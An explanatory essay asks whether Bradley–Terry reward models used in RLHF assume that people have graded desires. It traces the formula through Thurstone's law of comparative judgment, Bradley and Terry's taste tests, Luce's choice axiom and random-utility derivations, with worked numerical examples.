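# Do Bradley–Terry reward models assume that people have graded desires?

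## How a reward model turns comparisons into scores

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, called the reward score. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of responses, then use its scores to train a language model to give the kind of response that people choose. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. RLHF is useful because nobody has to write down what makes one answer to an open-ended request better than another. Judges only have to say which of two answers they prefer, and the reward model turns many of these choices into scores that an optimisation algorithm can increase.

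Reward models usually convert comparisons into scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had proposed a precursor, the law of comparative judgment, in 1927, and R. Duncan Luce showed in 1959 that the Bradley–Terry formula follows from an axiom about choice. The formula gives every response a hidden number and predicts choices from the differences between those numbers. Users often call the number a utility or a strength, which suggests that it measures how much somebody wants something. The formula can work well in practice whether or not it does.

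### From labels to scores

A training record contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a label showing which response the judge picked. For the prompt "How do I get limescale out of a kettle?", one response might recommend vinegar in two sentences, while the other gives the same advice as a numbered list with a warning about rinsing. Some teams instead ask judges to rank several responses. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, judges ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, which gives 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine.

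Judges often rate how much better one response is than the other. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point form that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point form without a tie from Anthropic's early work. Developers commonly discard these ratings before training and keep only which response was preferred. Meta made an exception for Llama 2 by adding a margin to the training objective, so that a response rated 5 had to outscore one rated 2 by more than it had to outscore one rated 4. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements from it. The usual data set therefore contains the same record whether a judge found A slightly clearer than B or found B intolerable.

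Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the scores of two responses to one prompt. The Bradley–Terry model gives the win probability, the probability that a judge picks A over B, as

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, usually written σ. It is the link function, which turns a score difference into a win probability. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability climbs towards 100%, without reaching it, as A's lead grows. The score difference is the natural logarithm of the odds that a judge picks A.

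Suppose a reward model gives A a score of 2.3 and B a score of 1.2. The gap is 1.1, $e^{-1.1}$ is about 0.33, and 1/1.33 is about 0.75. The model therefore predicts that A wins roughly three comparisons in four. Now add 10 to both scores. They become 12.3 and 11.2, the gap is still 1.1, and the prediction is still 75%. No quantity of comparisons could tell the two sets of scores apart, so the zero point is arbitrary. A score of 2.3 has no meaning on its own, and a negative score does not mark a bad response. (Comparing scores between different prompts raises a further difficulty, since each judge sees both responses under the same prompt.)

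The formula implies something that could be false. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the two score gaps of 1.1 add up to 2.2, which means A must beat C about 90% of the time. Real judges might prefer A to C at a different rate. A table of raw percentages could record that rate, but a model with a single score per response couldn't match it while also matching the other two.

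Training searches for scores under which the observed choices would have been probable. For a pair in which the judge picked A, the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$-\log \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

When A's score is 1.1 higher than B's, the loss is about 0.29 if the judge picked A and about 1.39 if the judge picked B, because a pick of B swaps the two scores in the formula. Each training step pushes the gap wider after a pick of A and narrower after a pick of B. The strength of the push equals the probability the model had given to the outcome that didn't happen, which is 0.25 after a pick of A and 0.75 after a pick of B. The gap therefore tracks the proportion of times judges pick A. If they pick A three times in four, three pushes of 0.25 to widen the gap balance one push of 0.75 to narrow it, and the gap settles at about 1.1. If they pick A every time, nothing in the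 loss narrows the gap, and it keeps growing for as long as training continues.

The scores come from a neural network, typically an existing language model with a small added output layer that reads the model's internal state at the end of the response and produces one number. Because the same network scores every text, a verdict on one pair also shifts the scores of responses that no judge has seen. The network has to generalise like this because the comparisons cover only a sparse set of prompts and responses and come from a small group of people, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). For most pairs, the network extrapolates the 75% from verdicts on other texts instead of calculating it from repeated judgements of the same pair.

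### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of the scores is to select responses. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several responses to a prompt and the system returns the highest scorer. Rejection sampling adds a training step. Developers generate perhaps 10 to 30 responses per prompt, or more, keep the top scorers, and fine-tune the language model on those. In Lambert's example, four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and developers keep the first. They would also keep it if the scores were 700, 3, 5 and 2, because only the order matters when they pick the best response to a single prompt.

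Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gap between scores, whatever that gap measures. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the average score, while a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it started. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result in closed form: the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$, where β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the starting model is equally likely to write A and B, and the gap is again 1.1, the trained model writes A three times as often as B at β = 1 and about 245 times as often at β = 5. Adding 10 to both scores still changes nothing, because the extra factor cancels.

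Developers now train language models with other signals as well as scores from human comparisons. They use automatic checks for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or code that must pass tests. For other tasks, language models make many of the judgements that people once made, partly because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and a model's costs less than a cent. He treats RLHF as one part of a larger training process, but still calls Bradley–Terry reward models the most common kind.

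The mixture varies widely across technical reports from 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing the conventional reward model with rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify, and with a "generative reward model" for the rest. A generative reward model is a language model that reasons its way to an assessment, in this case with the help of a rubric. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules, learned outcome reward models and generative ones, on the grounds that outcome models give steadier signals and generative models are harder to exploit. NVIDIA kept comparison at the centre of its chat training. The generative reward model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reads two responses side by side, scores each and ranks them. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) adds newly collected preference data and compares every response with a fixed one from another company's model. The 1952 formula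 is also still in use. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses the standard Bradley–Terry loss to train a reward model that predicts which of two websites people will prefer, and notes that such a model, given enough data from its own domain, can be more accurate and cheaper to run than an off-the-shelf language model acting as judge.

### What kind of number the score is

Ordinal numbers give only an order, while cardinal numbers also give the relative size of differences. In a race, the places first, second and third are ordinal, so they don't show whether the gap between first and second was larger than the gap between second and third. Finishing times of 60, 61 and 75 seconds are cardinal, and they show that the first gap was one second and the second was 14.

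Bradley–Terry scores form a cardinal scale with an arbitrary zero, like temperatures in Celsius. The rise from 20 to 30 degrees equals the rise from 30 to 40, but 40 degrees is not twice as hot as 20. Similarly, a gap of 2.2 between scores is twice a gap of 1.1, but the ratio of two scores has no useful meaning. The scores are therefore cardinal as descriptions of win probability, measured in log-odds. This does not show that they are cardinal descriptions of anything in the judges' minds.

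People ordinarily use "preference" to cover four different things: which response a judge prefers, how reliably judges choose it, how strongly they want it rather than the alternative, and how good it is. Distinguishing them helps explain why the conclusion does not follow.

How reliably judges choose one answer can differ from how strongly they prefer it. If two answers about cleaning a kettle are identical except that one misspells "vinegar", nearly every judge will pick the one without the error, so its win probability will be close to 100%, but hardly any of them will care. If a dead man's family compares a solemn draft of his eulogy with a funny one, they may split evenly, which gives a win probability of 50% even though each of them cares very much.

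A response can also win a comparison without being good. The winner is often incorrect, as Lambert stresses, and every response on offer may be wrong. If both kettle answers recommended mixing vinegar with bleach, which gives off poisonous gas, a judge who couldn't reject both would still pick one, and training would raise its score relative to the other.

Each label records which response one judge preferred on one occasion. From many labels, training estimates how reliably judges choose a response. Halpern and colleagues define the win probability as the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers response A, so a figure of 75% could mean that three in four people always pick A, or that everybody wavers and picks A three times in four. The standard loss includes neither how strongly judges prefer a response nor how good it is. A score can represent either one only under a further assumption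 that relates strength or goodness to the pattern of choices.

### The question

The formula still contains a graded number for each response. Does using it require assuming that the people who supplied the labels have graded desires?

The usual descriptions of reward models do not settle whether they assume that people have graded desires. Lambert describes the score in three different ways. He introduces the Bradley–Terry model as assuming that each item has a "latent strength", which observed preferences reflect with some noise. A few pages later he describes a reward model's output as the relative likelihood that a judge would choose the text, and he also calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well in RLHF. Halpern and colleagues report that Bradley–Terry reward learning is "usually read as statistical estimation of latent utilities", and object that this reading hides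 how the method settles disagreements between judges. Lambert also mentions that developers sometimes train the same model, with the same loss, on pairs made of a correct and an incorrect answer to a problem, where the label depends on correctness and not on anyone's wishes.

The score can be read in three ways, all compatible with the same data and training code. On the strength reading, the score measures how strongly people want or value a response, and their choices are noisy evidence of that strength. On the choice-tendency reading, the score summarises how likely judges are to pick one response over another, without indicating why they pick it. On the fitting-device reading, the score is a tool for predicting choices and ranking responses, and doing those jobs well is enough to justify it.

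## Thurstone's psychological scale

Thurstone came to the problem while teaching psychophysics at the University of Chicago in the 1920s. Psychophysics is the study of how physical quantities such as weight or brightness relate to how heavy or bright things seem. In its standard experiment, people judged which of two small cylinders was heavier. Thurstone found this dull and began asking students which of two nationalities they would rather associate with, or which of two crimes was worse. He tabulated the percentage who picked each item over every other. Decades later, in *The Measurement of Value*, he recalled wondering whether some theory could fit the whole table, so that he could erase a few entries and reconstruct them. A regression could also have filled the gaps, but he rejected it because it would not have explained why the percentages came out as they did.

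Thurstone published his answer, the law of comparative judgment, in 1927. Like the Bradley–Terry formula, it turns percentages into distances between items. But it uses a different link function and accounts for the ambiguity of each item, which the later formula leaves out.

### From a fluctuating impression to a percentage

Thurstone's first requirement in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* is to choose an attribute that a judge can think of as "more" or "less", such as weight, greyness or the excellence of handwriting. He pointed out in *Psychophysical Analysis* that a judge would put the same sheets of handwriting in a different order when looking for legibility or letter size instead of excellence.

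When a judge assesses the excellence of specimen A, something happens in the judge that makes A seem as good as it does. Thurstone deliberately gave this an odd name, the discriminal process. He wrote that readers could think of it as psychical, neural, chemical or electrical, because its nature made no difference to the law.

The process fluctuates, so the same judge may find the same specimen a little better or worse from one day to the next. Over many occasions the processes cluster around the most common one, whose position on the scale is A's scale value. A's discriminal dispersion is the standard deviation of the cluster, which measures how widely it spreads. An ambiguous item has a large dispersion. Thurstone's examples were beautiful but unusual handwriting and a specimen in German script, which might provoke reactions that had little to do with the quality of the writing.

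A comparison involves two processes, and the judge picks the item whose process is higher at the time. Suppose A has a scale value of 1, B has a scale value of 0, and both have a dispersion of 1. On Monday A's process has a value of 0.7 and B's has a value of −0.4, a difference of 1.1, so the judge picks A. On Tuesday the values are 0.1 for A and 0.6 for B, a difference of −0.5, so the judge picks B. Nobody observes these numbers, and the experimenter sees only the picks and, after several hundred trials, the percentage that went to A.

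### The equation and its five cases

Thurstone worked backwards from that percentage to the distance between the items. If the processes for each item follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the differences between them ordinarily follow one too. The average difference is the gap between the two scale values. A wins whenever the difference on the day is above zero, so A's win rate shows how many standard deviations the average lies above zero. Printed tables of the normal curve supply this number, which Thurstone wrote as $x_{12}$. It is 0 for a win rate of 50%, 0.674 for 75% and 1.28 for 90%. Multiplying it by the standard deviation of the differences gives the gap:

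$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the scale values, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the dispersions, and $r$ is the correlation between the two items' fluctuations within a single judgement. Thurstone described two opposing influences on $r$. A judge in a generous mood sees both specimens as better than usual, which makes $r$ positive, but a very fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse by contrast, which makes $r$ negative. With both dispersions at 1 and a win rate of 75%, the gap between the scale values is 0.67 if $r$ is 0.5, 0.95 if $r$ is zero, and 1.17 if $r$ is −0.5.

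In this form the equation can't be solved in practice. If every pair has its own $r$, each new comparison adds another unknown, so there are always more unknowns than observations. Thurstone therefore set out five cases, each of which adds an assumption or changes who does the judging.

| Case | What Thurstone assumed | Gap between two items |
|---|---|---|
| I | One judge compares each pair many times; $r$ is the same for all pairs | The full equation |
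| II | Many judges compare each pair once; their impressions of each item follow a normal curve | The full equation |
| III | As before, and $r$ is zero | $x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$ |
| IV | As before, and the dispersions differ only a little | $0.707\,x_{12}(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)$ |
| V | As before, and all dispersions are equal | $1.414\,x_{12}$, with the dispersion as the unit |

Case I needs at least five items. One item sets the zero point and the unit, which leaves nine unknowns (four scale values, four dispersions and $r$), and five items give ten pairs from which to estimate them. In Case V, one pair's win rate is enough to calculate the gap between the two items. If the win rate is 75%, the gap is 1.414 × 0.674, or about 0.95 dispersions.

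For a 75% win rate, the gap is 0.95 under Case V and 1.1 under Bradley–Terry, but the units differ, so the difference between these numbers isn't meaningful. The two models make similar predictions. If A beats B and B beats C 75% of the time each, the Case V gaps add up to 1.91 and A should beat C about 91% of the time, compared with 90% under Bradley–Terry.

Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling" and wanted its assumption of equal dispersions tested before anyone relied on it. If dispersions differ, two pairs can have the same win rate even though the items in one pair are farther apart on the scale than the items in the other. A standard Bradley–Terry reward model resembles Case V because it gives each response one score, with no second number for how ambiguous the response is to judge.

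Thurstone estimated the second number, the dispersion, in a study of crimes. For *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, he had 266 students underline the more serious offence in each of the 171 possible pairs of 19 offences. They had to choose one even if they were guessing. Seduction, then a crime in many American states, had a scale value of 2.273 and a dispersion of 0.438, while forgery had a scale value of 1.562 and a dispersion of 0.613. The difference between the scale values is 0.711. Taking $r$ as zero, the standard deviation of the differences is the square root of 0.438² + 0.613², or 0.753. Dividing 0.711 by 0.753 gives 0.94, which corresponds to a prediction that 83% of the students would rate seduction as worse, compared with the 82% who did.

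Other pairs fitted less well, with errors of 6 or 7 percentage points and occasionally 8 or 9. When students compared homicide with rape directly, 56% judged homicide more serious, but rape ended up higher on the scale because of how the two compared with the other offences. Thurstone thought this reversal might be due to unreliable data. It could also happen with perfectly reliable data, because each item's single number is fitted to many comparisons at once.

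### An artificial scale with a test attached

The derivation relies on the normal curve, which Thurstone justified in an unusual way, by defining the scale as whatever spacing makes the distributions of impressions normal. He did not claim that impressions of handwriting have a bell-shaped distribution on some scale inside the head, which would presuppose a scale that existed before anyone measured anything. He called the scale "at best an artificial construct" and added that if it had a physical reality, nobody had any idea what that might be like.

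A definition of this sort can be tested, but only with more than one specimen. Suppose one judge's possible impressions of handwriting are ordered from worst to best, with no distances marked between them. We can always choose distances that make the impressions produced by specimen A form a bell curve, so a fit to one specimen proves nothing. But once those distances are fixed, the impressions produced by B, C and D might not form bell curves. Thurstone described the procedure in much this way in a 1952 lecture also called *The Measurement of Value*. He said that the spacing starts out arbitrary, and that whether the same spacing works for different items is a matter of experimental fact.

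Nobody can observe the impressions, so the test uses percentages. Suppose that, under Case V, specimen K beats A 84% of the time and B 69% of the time. The corresponding values of $x$ are 1.0 and 0.5, which puts B above A by 1.414 × 0.5, or 0.71. This gap should be the same when A and B are compared with a different specimen, L. If L beats A 93% of the time ($x$ = 1.5), it should therefore beat B 84% of the time ($x$ = 1.0). If L beats B only 75% of the time, the gap is 1.17 and the scale is inconsistent.

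Thurstone reported that the normal curve usually passed tests of this kind, though it failed for certain stimuli. Some alternatives failed badly. A rectangular distribution, in which all impressions within a range are equally common, produced large discrepancies between predicted and observed percentages. He believed that only one shape of distribution could produce a consistent scale, but admitted that he lacked experimental proof. The test is less decisive than he hoped. In the example of A, B and C above, the normal and logistic curves differ by about one percentage point. With 266 judges, the sampling error on a percentage near 90 is almost two points, so he could not have used that comparison to tell which curve was right.

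In *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, Thurstone wrote of a perceptual quality on the continuum: "It is not a number. It is not a quantity." One impression of handwriting is not twice as good as another, and it has no parts to add up. He called the continuum imaginary and said it didn't matter whether the impressions were really spaced out, so long as they behaved as though they were. For experimental purposes, the scale was a scale of frequencies. Thurstone explained in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that the percentages are proportions of similar judgements, not correct answers, and that the only evidence for the scale is that all these proportions are consistent with one another.

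Yet the same writings make psychological claims. The unit Thurstone proposed, the dispersion of one chosen item, was explicitly mental, unlike physical units such as grams. He also used the scale to explain things that a summary of percentages could not. He suggested that observers who practise comparing two lights get better at telling them apart because their impressions fluctuate less, not because one light has come to look brighter. Either change would raise the percentage of correct answers, so the distinction makes sense only if the scale value and the dispersion refer to something about the observer.

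The two sets of remarks are compatible because Thurstone assumed little about the discriminal process. He needed it to differ from item to item, to fluctuate, and to determine which item a person picks. He did not need it to come in amounts, and in *Psychophysical Analysis* he explicitly declined to assume that sensations have intensity or magnitude. All the distances on the scale come from the frequencies. The original law therefore makes a psychological assumption, but a much weaker one than graded desire.

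### From one judge to many

The definition works for Case I, in which one person repeats every comparison. In Case II, each member of a group makes every comparison once, and Thurstone conceded that the normal curve is then an assumption about the group rather than part of the definition. The equation is the same, but a 75% win rate for A over B in Case I means that one judge's impressions of the two overlapped enough for B to win a quarter of the time, while in Case II it means that a quarter of the people picked B. An item's dispersion in Case II therefore includes disagreement between people as well as each person's wavering.

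Thurstone thought the step from Case I to Case II was probably safe for lifted weights and less certain for handwriting or English compositions. He accepted it for practical purposes, provided that prejudices about particular features of a specimen had not divided the group "in some curious way". In the study of crimes he called it "a weak point in the argument". Training data for reward models are even further from Case I than Case II is, because in Case II every judge compares every pair, and no annotator could do that for the responses in a modern data set.

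In 1928, Thurstone deliberately tested the assumption under difficult conditions. For *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, he asked 239 undergraduates which of two groups they would rather associate with. His list of 21 groups, which made 210 pairs, mixed nationalities with racial and religious groups, and he did not try to make the student sample more uniform. He used Case V, the crudest version of the law, and its predicted percentages differed from the observed ones by 3 points on average. To see how much of this error was noise, he had included 21 of the pairs twice, and the two sets of answers differed by about 2 points.

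The scale fit worst for Jews, with an average error of 6 points. About 15% of the students were Jewish, and prejudice against Jews was common among the others. Thurstone suspected that attitudes toward Jews were unusually spread out, or that the distribution "might even be bimodal", with one peak for each camp. If the students really were divided this way, the scale still gave Jews a single position with an error of only a few points, and the average error over all 21 groups did not reveal the problem.

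Thurstone became less confident in the assumption over time. In *The Measurement of Value* he remarked that one could hardly expect liking for artichokes or oysters to be normally distributed. He proposed that each person repeat their judgements and that the experimenter build the scale from how consistent each person was. The experimenter could then find out whether the group's distribution was normal, lopsided or double-peaked, instead of assuming its shape.

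### From weights to likes and dislikes

Many of Thurstone's examples have nothing to do with wanting. The same equation applies whether a judge is deciding which of two cylinders is heavier or choosing between companions. What the scale describes depends on the question the experimenter asks. If an annotator picks the more accurate of two chatbot answers, then in Thurstone's terms the result is a scale of perceived accuracy.

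He used this separation when he turned to political and social attitudes. For the scales in *Attitudes Can Be Measured*, Thurstone asked several hundred readers to arrange statements about war from the most pacifist to the most militarist, ignoring their own opinions. Other people would later say which statements they agreed with, and their answers would place them on the scale. He saw no reason to expect people's own opinions to follow a normal curve. The scale only had to capture how militarist each statement sounded, and he hoped that pacifists and militarists would agree about that. A colleague named Hinckley tested the idea by having three groups of judges sort 114 statements about Black Americans into piles: white students who were friendly towards Black people, white students who considered them inferior, and educated Black judges. Thurstone reported in *The Measurement of Social Attitudes*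 that the three scales were practically identical.

The nationality study was different because the students were stating their own preferences. Thurstone said that its scale values measured affect, meaning feeling for or against something, and that they described the students as much as the nationalities. Italian or Russian students would have produced very different numbers. He said that "affect can be measured", although economists and other social scientists had declared that it could not.

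Part of Thurstone's evidence was an experiment by Frederick Eggan, who gave out 1,500 forms with the same list of nationalities and five different questions. Some students said whom they would rather have as a fellow student, others whom they would rather have their sister marry. All five questions put the nationalities in the same order, and Thurstone inferred that a general like or dislike lay behind the answers. That inference is reasonable for the order, but he mentioned in the 1952 lecture that the percentages differed considerably between questions. He guessed that the wording had changed the dispersions but had little effect on the order. He did not show that the distances between nationalities stayed the same, which a scale of how strongly people like things would also require.

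By this stage Thurstone was treating attitudes as more than patterns of choice. He told the 1952 audience that a man might be entirely consistent in what he said and did about a controversial issue, and that both could still misrepresent his attitude. But he also regarded attitude as a hypothetical quantity, like force or momentum in physics. People measure such a quantity by its supposed effects and keep the concept only while the measurements agree.

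In the same lecture he said that economists faced the same problem when they tried to measure utility. Paired comparisons gave him the distances between items but no natural zero, the point where liking turns into disliking. To find one, he asked several hundred people about birthday presents, including whether they would prefer A and B together or C alone. Suppose that ordinary comparisons put A at 1, B at 2 and C at 6 from an arbitrary zero, and that people find A and B together exactly as attractive as C. If the value of two presents together is the sum of their separate values, the true zero must be 3 points lower, which makes the values 4, 5 and 9. Adding 10 to every value would then spoil the prediction, though it never affects predictions about single presents compared with each other. Thurstone later wrote that the experiment had located the zero and that the values did add up.

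## From Bradley–Terry and Luce to the reward-modelling objective

Bradley and Terry proposed their formula in 1952 as a tool for analysing taste tests. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) traced his interest to experiments in which people compare foods by taste, smell or colour, with no natural scale for measuring the result. Offering two samples at a time makes sense because tasters judge more easily with few samples in front of them and their senses tire. Bradley and Terry wanted a statistical method for deciding whether tasters really favoured one recipe over another, whereas Thurstone had wanted a theory that explained the percentages in a table of comparisons.

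### Taste tests and worth

With only two items, an experimenter needs one number, the probability that a taster picks the first. Bradley wrote that this probability and its counterpart for the second item are "in some sense" measures of "worth", and he kept the quotation marks around the word. For a longer list, he and Terry gave each item a positive number π and postulated that

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A+\pi_B}$$

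An item with a worth of 3 therefore beats an item with a worth of 1 three times in four. Doubling every worth does not change the predictions, so Bradley and Terry required the worths to sum to 1. Bradley called the extension from two items to many heuristic, and he and Terry did not derive it from an account of what happens inside a taster.

Reward models use the same formula but score each option by the logarithm of its worth, $r = \ln \pi$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $\pi_A$ then gives the logistic function of $r_A - r_B$. Adding a constant, such as 10, to every reward score multiplies every worth by the same number, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

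Bradley illustrated the method with data Dykstra published in 1960. Tasters made 372 comparisons among four versions of a product, but nobody compared version 3 with version 4. The calculation starts from four equal worths and adjusts them until each version's predicted total of wins matches its actual total. After about ten rounds, the worths settled at 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. Version 2 should therefore beat version 1 in 83% of tastings, and it did in 80%. For all five pairs that the tasters compared, the predictions came within about 4 percentage points, and a standard test gave no reason to doubt the model. The worths also imply that version 3 would beat version 4 about 62% of the time, although nobody compared them.

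In Bradley and Terry's own 1952 example, two tasters compared pork roasts from pigs on three diets, each judging every pair of diets five times. Diet 1 won only one of its ten comparisons with the first taster but seven of ten with the second. Pooled, the three diets had 8, 12 and 10 wins out of 20, which looks like near indifference. Bradley attributed almost all of the differences to disagreement between the tasters, so the pooled worths (0.25, 0.43 and 0.33) describe neither of them.

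The tasters might report which sample they preferred, or which was sweeter, smoother or whiter, and Bradley wrote that he would "loosely refer to preference judgments" in either case. So "worth" did not have to mean how much they liked a sample. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already published the formula in the late 1920s for rating chess players, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. In chess, the hidden number stands for how well someone plays, and a game's result does not depend on who anybody wants to win.

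### Luce's choice axiom

Luce arrived at the same formula in 1959 from a condition on choices among any number of options. Let $P_T(A)$ be the probability that somebody picks A from a set T, and let S be a smaller set that also contains A. The choice axiom is the condition that

$$P_S(A) = \frac{P_T(A)}{\sum_{k \in S} P_T(k)}$$

In other words, taking options away doesn't change how often people choose the remaining ones relative to each other. Suppose people choose among three responses and pick A 9 times in 13, B 3 times and C once. Without C, A and B account for 12 of those picks, so A should beat B 9 times in 12, or 75%. Without A, B should beat C 3 times in 4, also 75%. Without B, A should beat C 9 times in 10.

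Luce based his argument for the axiom on the idea that people often choose in stages, first narrowing the options and then picking from those that remain. How someone narrows the options may well affect a complicated decision, but he argued that for a simple one, the probability of ending up with A should be the same whichever smaller set the person narrows them to first.

The positive numbers follow in two lines. Take T to be the full set of options, and define $v_A$ as $P_T(A)$ multiplied by any positive constant. Substituting into the axiom makes the constant cancel, which leaves the ratio rule:

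$$P_S(A) = \frac{v_A}{\sum_{k \in S} v_k}$$

When S contains only A and B, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, with $v$ in place of $\pi$. The numbers are unique up to a common multiplier, so in the example they could be 9, 3 and 1, or 90, 30 and 10. To see why, suppose that another set of positive numbers, $w$, also satisfies the rule. For the full set, $P_T(A)$ is then $w_A$ divided by the sum of all the $w$'s. Since $v_A$ is a constant times $P_T(A)$, it is also a constant times $w_A$, and that multiplier is the same for every option.

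Under the ratio rule, the odds that A beats B are $v_A/v_B$. Odds multiply along a chain because $v_B$ cancels in the product $(v_A/v_B)(v_B/v_C)$. If A beats B with odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 3 to 1, A beats C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Adding two score gaps of 1.1 is the same calculation in logarithms. In 1955, the statistician I. J. Good started from the multiplication of odds and reached the same model.

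Equivalently, the condition requires a cycle to be equally likely in either direction. The chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.10, or about 5.6%. The chance of the opposite cycle, in which A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, is the same, at 0.90 × 0.25 × 0.25.

This condition on cycles, which Luce and Patrick Suppes called the product rule, matters for reward models because their data usually consist of pairwise comparisons. In *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) point out that the choice axiom cannot be tested when people only choose between two options, because it relates choices from larger sets to choices from smaller ones. The product rule can still fail, but only if the comparisons form a loop. If judges compare A with B and B with C, but never A with C, the Bradley–Terry formula can reproduce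 any two choice percentages strictly between 0% and 100%. A prompt with only two responses contains no loop, so its labels cannot contradict Bradley–Terry.

Alós-Ferrer and Mihm also show that choices fix the ratios between options only where a chain of comparisons links them. Two groups with no link between them have separate multipliers, and the choices do not determine how these relate. Judges of language models usually compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt forms a separate group. The network scores all the responses on what looks like a single scale, but that scale comes from how the network generalises from one text to another.

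Even within a group, the comparisons may not give finite scores. Hamilton and colleagues quote a condition from Lester Ford's 1957 paper on the model, which requires that however we split the items into two sets, some item in each set has beaten an item in the other. A response that wins its only comparison breaks this condition, but its reward score stays finite because the network shares its weights between responses and developers stop training.

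Luce's axiom constrains only the choice frequencies that an experimenter can observe, so a mechanism with no preferences can satisfy it. Suppose an urn contains nine balls marked A, three marked B and one marked C. It "chooses" from a set of these letters when someone draws balls at random, putting each one back, until a letter in the set comes up. The urn obeys the axiom exactly, and its positive numbers are 9, 3 and 1. People do not always obey it. A well-known example due to Gérard Debreu, which Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer describe, involves a choice between a train and two nearly identical buses.

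### Deriving the formula from noisy impressions

Luce noticed in 1959 that his axiom and Thurstone's theory make almost identical predictions for pairs, even though Thurstone described unobservable impressions and Luce described observable frequencies. The similarity is more than a coincidence, because a small change to Thurstone's Case V, the version in which all items are equally ambiguous, turns it into the ratio rule.

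In a random utility model, each option has a fixed scale value $u$ plus random noise $X$, and the judge picks the option with the highest total. Case V is a random utility model with normal noise. Suppose instead that each option's noise independently follows the Gumbel (or double exponential) distribution, for which the probability that $X$ is below $x$ is $e^{-e^{-x}}$. Its curve has a single hump, like the normal curve, but a longer tail towards high values.

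Eric Holman and Anthony Marley found that this noise produces Luce's rule. The proof turns the choice into a race. A Gumbel variable can be written as $-\ln Y$, where $Y$ is the waiting time, in minutes, for an event that occurs at random once a minute on average. If we write the scale value as $u_A = \ln v_A$, the total for option A is

$$u_A + X_A = \ln v_A - \ln Y_A = \ln\frac{v_A}{Y_A}$$

The option with the highest total is therefore the one with the smallest $Y/v$. For option A, $Y/v_A$ is the waiting time for an event that occurs $v_A$ times a minute on average. The judge in effect chooses the option whose event happens first. If A's event occurs three times a minute on average and B's once, three of every four events are A's, so A's comes first with probability 75%. With more options, the probability of choosing A is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the ratio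 rule.

For two options, the difference between the two Gumbel variables has a logistic distribution. The win probability is then the logistic function of $u_A - u_B$, so the reward score $r$ corresponds to Thurstone's scale value. Someone who already believes in noisy inner values can read Bradley–Terry as a theory of how those values produce choices. But although Gumbel noise implies the formula, the formula could be true for other reasons.

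### What pairwise choices leave open

In *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, Yellott (1977) considered models in which every option's noise is independent and has the same distribution. He showed that, for choices between pairs, other noise distributions besides the Gumbel also give Luce's rule.

The easiest alternative is the Gumbel curve flipped left to right, so its long tail points towards low values. The difference between two flipped variables is still logistic, so every pairwise prediction stays the same. With $v$ values of 9, 3 and 1, either version has A beating B 75% of the time, B beating C 75% and A beating C 90%. The two versions differ when a judge chooses among all three options at once. Ordinary Gumbel noise gives 69% for A, 23% for B and 8% for C. Flipped noise gives 73%, 23% and 4%, which breaks the choice axiom because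 the odds of A over B are now slightly higher than the 3 to 1 in the pairwise comparison.

The mathematician R. G. Laha had constructed another distribution, neither the Gumbel nor its mirror image, for which the difference between two independent draws is still logistic. Its formula fills at least a page, and Yellott remarked that nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on it. But it is a legitimate random utility model, and we could not distinguish it from the Gumbel version however many pairwise choices we observed.

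If an experiment has at least three options and covers every triple and larger set as well as every pair, the Gumbel is the only noise distribution in this class of models that reproduces the choice axiom. Yellott found a second property unique to the Gumbel. Suppose someone can choose one drink from a table with a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then one from a table with ten identical copies of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should be the same at both tables. In this class of models, that holds for every number of copies only if the noise is Gumbel.

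The reason is how the highest of several noisy impressions is distributed. Only the best of the ten coffees can be chosen, and the highest of ten Gumbel variables is another Gumbel variable, shifted up by ln 10. Tea and milk get the same shift, so each drink's share stays the same. The highest of ten normal variables also shifts up, but it varies less than a single one, so differences in scale value matter more and the favourite drink's share grows. The argument assumes that ten identical cups produce ten independent impressions, which is implausible.

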